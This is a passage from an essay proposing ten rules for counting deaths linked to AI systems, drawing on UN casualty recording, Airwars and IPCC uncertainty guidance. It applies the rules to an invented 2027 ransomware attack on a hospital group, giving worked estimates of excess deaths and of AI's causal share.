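Late harms would also be hard to assess at the first question, because the link between an AI system and a death can take years to confirm. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no action, partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. An assessor should therefore be able to reopen a case that was dismissed for lack of evidence. If the time limit for grouping harms were one year, assessors could not combine deaths that occurred three years apart, even if the same tool had missed the patients' tumours in the same month. Grouping by the date of the tool's error would avoid this.

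Some harms have no separate incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions, and their main example is the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who, according to OpenAI, show signs of a possible mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. An emergency rule would be triggered permanently if it covered this condition, or never if it required a distinct event. They propose adapting the approach of banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and act when losses exceed it. AI companies would first agree on common categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and regulators would respond to an unusual rise in the rate or severity.

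An alarm that responds only to changes in the rate of harm is sensible for harms that change quickly, but it works less well for slow ones. If a tool has missed one tumour in ten since hospitals installed it, that failure rate is already part of the normal level, and the alarm will not go off. Regulators would also need a limit on the rate itself, set by comparison with what patients could expect without the tool.

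## A proposed set of counting rules, applied to a hospital attack

Laws, databases and escalation schemes each deal with part of the problem of late harms with several causes, but none tracks a death from the first suspicion to the last correction. The ten rules proposed below are meant to do that. No database or regulator has adopted them as a set.

1. State the purpose of the count and the causal test before opening any file. Someone who picks the test afterwards can pick the answer too.
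2. Grade the AI system's causal role separately at each step. Strong evidence that AI helped criminals break into a hospital is not evidence that the break-in killed anyone.
3. Report identified deaths and excess deaths on separate lines, and never add them. The same person can be in both.
4. Name the other causes. A reader who sees only AI in the record will assume that AI did all the harm.
5. Give both a full and a fractional count. The full count shows how much harm AI had a part in, and the fractional count leaves room for the other causes.
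6. Give AI's share as a range, with a reason for each end. A single figure would hide how little anyone knows about what would have happened without AI.
7. Fix the counting windows in advance, and decide which figure takes precedence if two disagree. Otherwise the publisher can wait for the window that suits it.
8. Date each harm by when it happened, and keep the date of the AI system's action. People suffer on the first date, but only the second can identify the version of the system involved.
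9. Revise on a schedule, and keep the old totals. Fixed dates make it harder to revise only when the new figure is convenient.
10. Write "not estimated" if the evidence can't support even an order of magnitude. Readers remember a number long after they have forgotten the doubts about it.

### Precedents in war and climate science

People who count war deaths face biased witnesses, missing bodies and disputed causes. The closest model for these rules is *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), which describes the practice of the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). OHCHR advises recorders to settle a count's purpose and scope at the start, and warns that frequent changes of definition can make older data unusable. Recorders should also publish their standard of proof, which for the UN is normally "reasonable grounds to believe". They needn't wait for a legal judgement, because recording a death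 does not imply that anyone broke the law. Every Casualty's *Consistency in casualty recording* adds that recorders should always indicate a change of method.

The UN's work on Syria is a precedent for abstaining. In 2014 OHCHR suspended its count, which had reached 191,369, because it could no longer verify deaths to its own standard. It resumed in 2019. UN News (2022) reported an estimate of 306,887 civilians killed over ten years, made up of 143,350 documented deaths and 163,537 that statisticians had estimated.

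Adding those two figures was legitimate because the estimate covered only deaths that nobody had documented. The statisticians estimated those deaths from the overlap between lists of victims. In a simple example, one list has 100 names, another has 80, and 40 names are on both. The first list contains half the names on the second, so if the lists are independent, it probably contains about half of all the deaths, which puts the total at about 200. Together the lists name 140 people, so about 60 are missing from both. An estimate of excess deaths at a hospital already includes the identified deaths, so adding the two figures would count those deaths twice.

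Casualty recording is a weaker precedent for counting excess deaths. OHCHR's figures for Syria excluded people who died mainly because the war had cut them off from essential goods and services. A patient who dies because a hospital's computers are down is more like those people than like someone killed by a shell.

Climate scientists have more experience with estimates. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes six levels of precision for the reports of the UN's climate panel. At the lowest level, the evidence may not even show whether a quantity is positive or negative, and scientists explain what it depends on instead of giving a figure. The higher levels are a direction, an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and a full probability distribution. Scientists should choose the most informative level the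 evidence can support.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask scientists to consider judging causes and effects separately, and to explain what determines the ends of a range. They suggest each scientist write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. The phrase "about as likely as not" means a probability of 33% to 66%, and scientists should not use it to mean they don't know. Likewise, an analyst with no evidence about AI's share shouldn't put it at 50%.

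Graded terms can still cause confusion. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later climate reports, mentions criticism that scientists had applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that readers who see only the words translate them into a wide range of numbers. Editors who grade AI incidents should use one scale and print a probability beside the grade whenever they have a basis for estimating it.

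### The attack

In an invented case, criminals use an AI tool in December 2026 to look for weaknesses in the network of a large hospital group. The tool finds an out-of-date server. On 11 January 2027 the criminals get in through that server and lock the group's files, so staff have to work on paper for three weeks. The group has 3,000 inpatients when the attack begins.

A small team sets up a public record of the harm. Before it collects any data, it makes these choices:

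- The purpose is to estimate how many deaths the attack caused and how many of them depended on AI.
- The causal test is the but-for test, with the NESS test in reserve. The comparison is with the same criminals working without AI.
- The first estimate of excess deaths will cover deaths in hospital. A count of deaths anywhere within 90 days of the attack will replace it once the data exist.
- An identified death can count if it happens within three years. After that, the team will need a finding by a coroner or a court.
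- Updates will appear after 30 days, one year and three years.

At similar hospitals that were working normally, 3.3% of inpatients died in hospital, so the team would expect 99 deaths among the 3,000. Instead, 135 patients die, or 4.5%. That is 36 excess deaths, a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which is close to one of the estimates in the manuscript by Neprash and colleagues. The 3.3% baseline is probably too low for patients already in hospital, but the 36 depends only on the difference between the two rates. Even if the baseline is exactly right, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 14 to 58 excess deaths.

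An inquest finds that a nine-hour delay in a blood test result contributed more than minimally to the death of a man with heart failure. Reviewers are still examining four other deaths. All five patients are already among the 135, so the team doesn't add them to the 36.

The team then turns to AI's part in the attack. Police have seized the criminals' logs, which show that the AI tool found the server. That makes AI a probable contributing cause of the break-in, but the criminals might have found another way in. Before they started using AI, they had broken into five of the ten similar hospital groups they attacked, which suggests a 50% chance of success without it. Skilled testers who worked without AI on a copy of the network got in within three months on nine of ten attempts, which suggests 90%. The chance that the attack depended on AI is therefore between 10% and 50%, and the proportional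 rule gives:

- 36 × 0.1 = 3.6 deaths
- 36 × 0.5 = 18 deaths

On these figures, AI fails the but-for test because the chance that the attack would have failed without it is at most 50%. It passes the NESS test because the weakness it found was a necessary part of the route the criminals took. The record therefore includes AI as a cause, labelled as passing only the NESS test. AI's full count is 36 deaths and its fractional count is 3.6 to 18. The remaining 18 to 32.4 deaths are the number expected without AI. Dividing the AI-dependent deaths further, for example between the AI tool and the out-of-date server, would require a separate column.

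The range of 3.6 to 18 leaves out the uncertainty in the figure of 36. Combining the extremes of both ranges gives 1.4 to 29 deaths, although the two quantities are unlikely to be at their extremes together. The top is about 21 times the bottom, well below the factor of 100 at which Mengesha and colleagues abstain, so the team can publish a rough estimate.

### The record at three dates

| | 30 days | One year | Three years |
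|---|---|---|---|
| Identified deaths to which delay contributed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths under review | 5 | 4 | 0 (two rejected, one unassessable) |
| Excess deaths (AI's full count) | Not estimated | 36 in hospital (14 to 58) | 2 anywhere within 90 days (−30 to 34) |
| Excess deaths that depended on AI (fractional count) | Not estimated | 3.6 to 18 | Not estimated |
| AI's role in the attack | Conditional | Probable | Probable |
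| Other causes | Not known | Criminals; out-of-date server; slow switch to paper; patients' illnesses | Same |
| Earlier totals | None | 0 identified, 5 under review | 1 identified, 4 under review; 36 excess deaths in hospital, of which 3.6 to 18 depended on AI |

At 30 days, the police have not released the criminals' logs and nobody has compared the death rate with that of other hospitals. The team therefore writes "not estimated". It lists all the recorded deaths under 2027, the year they happened, although the criminals used the AI tool in December 2026.

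The estimate changes most in the third year, when researchers match the 3,000 patients with a national register of deaths. They would have expected 300 to die within 90 days of the attack, in hospital or elsewhere, and 302 did. The excess is 2 deaths, with a 95% range from −30 to 34. This range just excludes the earlier estimate of 36, but an excess of 20 is still quite possible. A headline could accurately report "no clear excess within 90 days", but not that the attack killed nobody.

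The team had decided before the attack's effects were known that the 90-day figure would take precedence. Otherwise, critics could accuse the hospital group of choosing the lower figure, or the team of clinging to the higher one. The earlier total of 36 stays in the record because more patients than expected did die in hospital. As with the American ransomware attacks, some deaths may only have come sooner, or happened in hospital instead of at home.

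The identified deaths also stay in the count. An excess near zero is consistent with the coroner's findings, because the attack may have prevented other deaths. Meanwhile, reviewers have found that delay contributed to one of the four pending deaths and have rejected two others. They can't assess the fourth because the hospital lost the paper notes.

The team withdraws the figure for AI's share because the excess could be above or below zero, and 10% to 50% of a number with an unknown sign means very little. The record is less precise after three years than after one, even though the evidence is better, and on the climate panel's scale it has gone from a range back to the lowest level. If the register had shown 336 deaths instead of 302, the excess would still have been 36 deaths and AI's share 3.6 to 18.

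### Three careless counts

Suppose that three people each publish a death toll from the one-year record.

A spokesman for the AI tool's maker reports 1 death, because an inquest has linked only one to the attack. That is the correct number of confirmed cases, but he presents it as the whole harm. He treats the four unfinished reviews as if they had ruled out the attack as a cause, and he ignores the statistical evidence. Casualty recorders avoid this mistake by labelling such a count as a minimum. *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a brief on the war in Iran by HRA, CIVIC and Airwars, gives 1,443 civilian deaths as a minimum and says the number will probably rise.

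A security company announces that AI killed 36 people. It has left out the range of 14 to 58, which makes an estimate look like a count of identified victims. It has also attributed every death to AI, although the criminals had at least an even chance of breaking in without it. A fair description of the full count would have been "An attack in which criminals used AI led to about 36 excess deaths in hospital."

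A journalist adds the 36 excess deaths, the confirmed death and the four under review, and reports 41. This counts the five investigated patients twice and treats an open review as a finding. Of the three totals, 41 is the only one that doesn't correctly describe anything, even though it uses every number in the record.

An accurate report needs two sentences, such as "An inquest has linked one death to the attack, and reviewers are examining four more. Separately, researchers estimate that 36 more inpatients died than expected (95% range 14 to 58), and that there is a 10–50% chance the attack would have failed without AI."

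### Objections to the rules

For a single attack, a figure between 3.6 and 18 deaths cannot be right. None of the roughly 36 excess deaths depended on AI if the criminals would have got in and done the same damage without it, and all of them did if the criminals would have failed. The fractions are useful only for totals over many attacks. For one attack, it is clearer to give a 10–50% chance that all of the excess deaths depended on AI. Nobody should assign a fraction of a death to an identified person, because the person's family would rightly find it offensive.

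Given a range, the tool's maker will quote 3.6 and its critics will quote 18. But a single figure would only move the argument to how the team chose it, and the reasons attached to the range make selective quotation harder to defend. To defend 3.6, the maker would have to argue that skilled testers with a copy of the network are a fair substitute for criminals, while critics defending 18 would have to argue that the gang's record against other hospitals is a good guide to this one. A range also shows which facts are firm. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in wars, gives a minimum and a maximum in each entry, as its *Methodology note* (2023) explains. Its entry for one airstrike in Tehran on 1 March 2026 lists five people killed, but between 12 and 89 injured.

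Strict grades can excuse companies, particularly if the top grade depends on an admission. Airwars grades civilian harm as "confirmed" only when the side responsible has accepted responsibility. In mid-2026, 423 of the roughly 13,000 graded incidents in Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive*, or about 3%, had that grade. Counting only those incidents would let an army keep its total at zero by admitting nothing. Airwars avoids this by also publishing incidents with other grades, including 6,422 graded "fair" because the public reporting is reasonably good.

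No causal grade for an AI incident should require the company to admit anything. Even then, a company could keep a case at "possible" or "unassessable" by refusing to release its logs. The editors should therefore record who holds the missing evidence and whether they asked for it, so that readers don't take "unassessable" to mean the company was cleared.

Loose grades carry the opposite risk, that a few dozen "possible" cases end up in a headline as deaths caused by AI. Editors can prevent most of this by never publishing a total that combines grades. They can also publish what became of earlier cases. If reviewers eventually reject three-quarters of the deaths initially graded "possible", readers will know how seriously to take the next one. This works only if editors keep rejected cases visible. Airwars still lists 280 incidents that it has "discounted" because new information suggested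 that the original reports were wrong.

The complaint that small databases lack the resources for all this is largely correct. The full record needs a statistician, access to patients' data and somebody who will still be responsible for it in 2030. OHCHR advises organisations to weigh the resources needed to record casualties against the good their staff could do in other ways. A team of two part-time editors should not attempt the full set of rules.

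### A minimum version for a small team

OHCHR separates the minimum data that a record needs from data that are merely desirable, and doesn't always require a victim's name. Every Casualty's *What data should casualty recorders collect?* similarly treats the number killed as the lowest level of detail that a record needs about casualties. A small team that tracks AI incidents could manage with six fields:

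- the harm, with one sentence on how the AI system helped to cause it
- a causal grade for that harm
- the number of identified victims, with any published estimate and its range on a separate line
- the other causes that the sources name
- the dates of the harm and of the AI system's action, or "not known"
- the date when someone will check the entry again.

The team makes no estimates of its own. It writes "not estimated" for AI's share unless someone else has published a figure and explained where it comes from. It also needs one page of rules that fix the purpose, the causal test and the windows for every entry, so editors don't have to settle them each time.

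Filling in the six fields would fit into work editors already do. Atherton and McGregor give editors of the AI Incident Database a "60-second check", which includes whether AI passes the but-for test and whether someone has mistaken a later lawsuit for a new event. The six fields would take longer. At ten minutes an entry, the 362 incidents the database held for 2025 would take about 60 hours. If the team filled in the fields only for deaths and for harms that appeared more than a year late, and these made up a tenth of the entries, the work would take about six hours, plus the later checks.

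For the hospital attack, the entry after one year could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and AI's role | Patients died after criminals locked a hospital group's files. An AI tool found the server through which they got in |
| Causal grade | Probable for AI's part in the attack and for the attack's part in one death. Possible for AI's part in that death, because the criminals might have got in without it |
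| Number harmed | Identified: one death, with four under review. Published estimate: 36 excess deaths in hospital (14 to 58). AI's share: not estimated |
| Other causes | Criminals; out-of-date server; slow switch to paper; patients' illnesses |
| Dates | Harm: from 11 January 2027. AI system's action: December 2026 |
| Next check | January 2030 |
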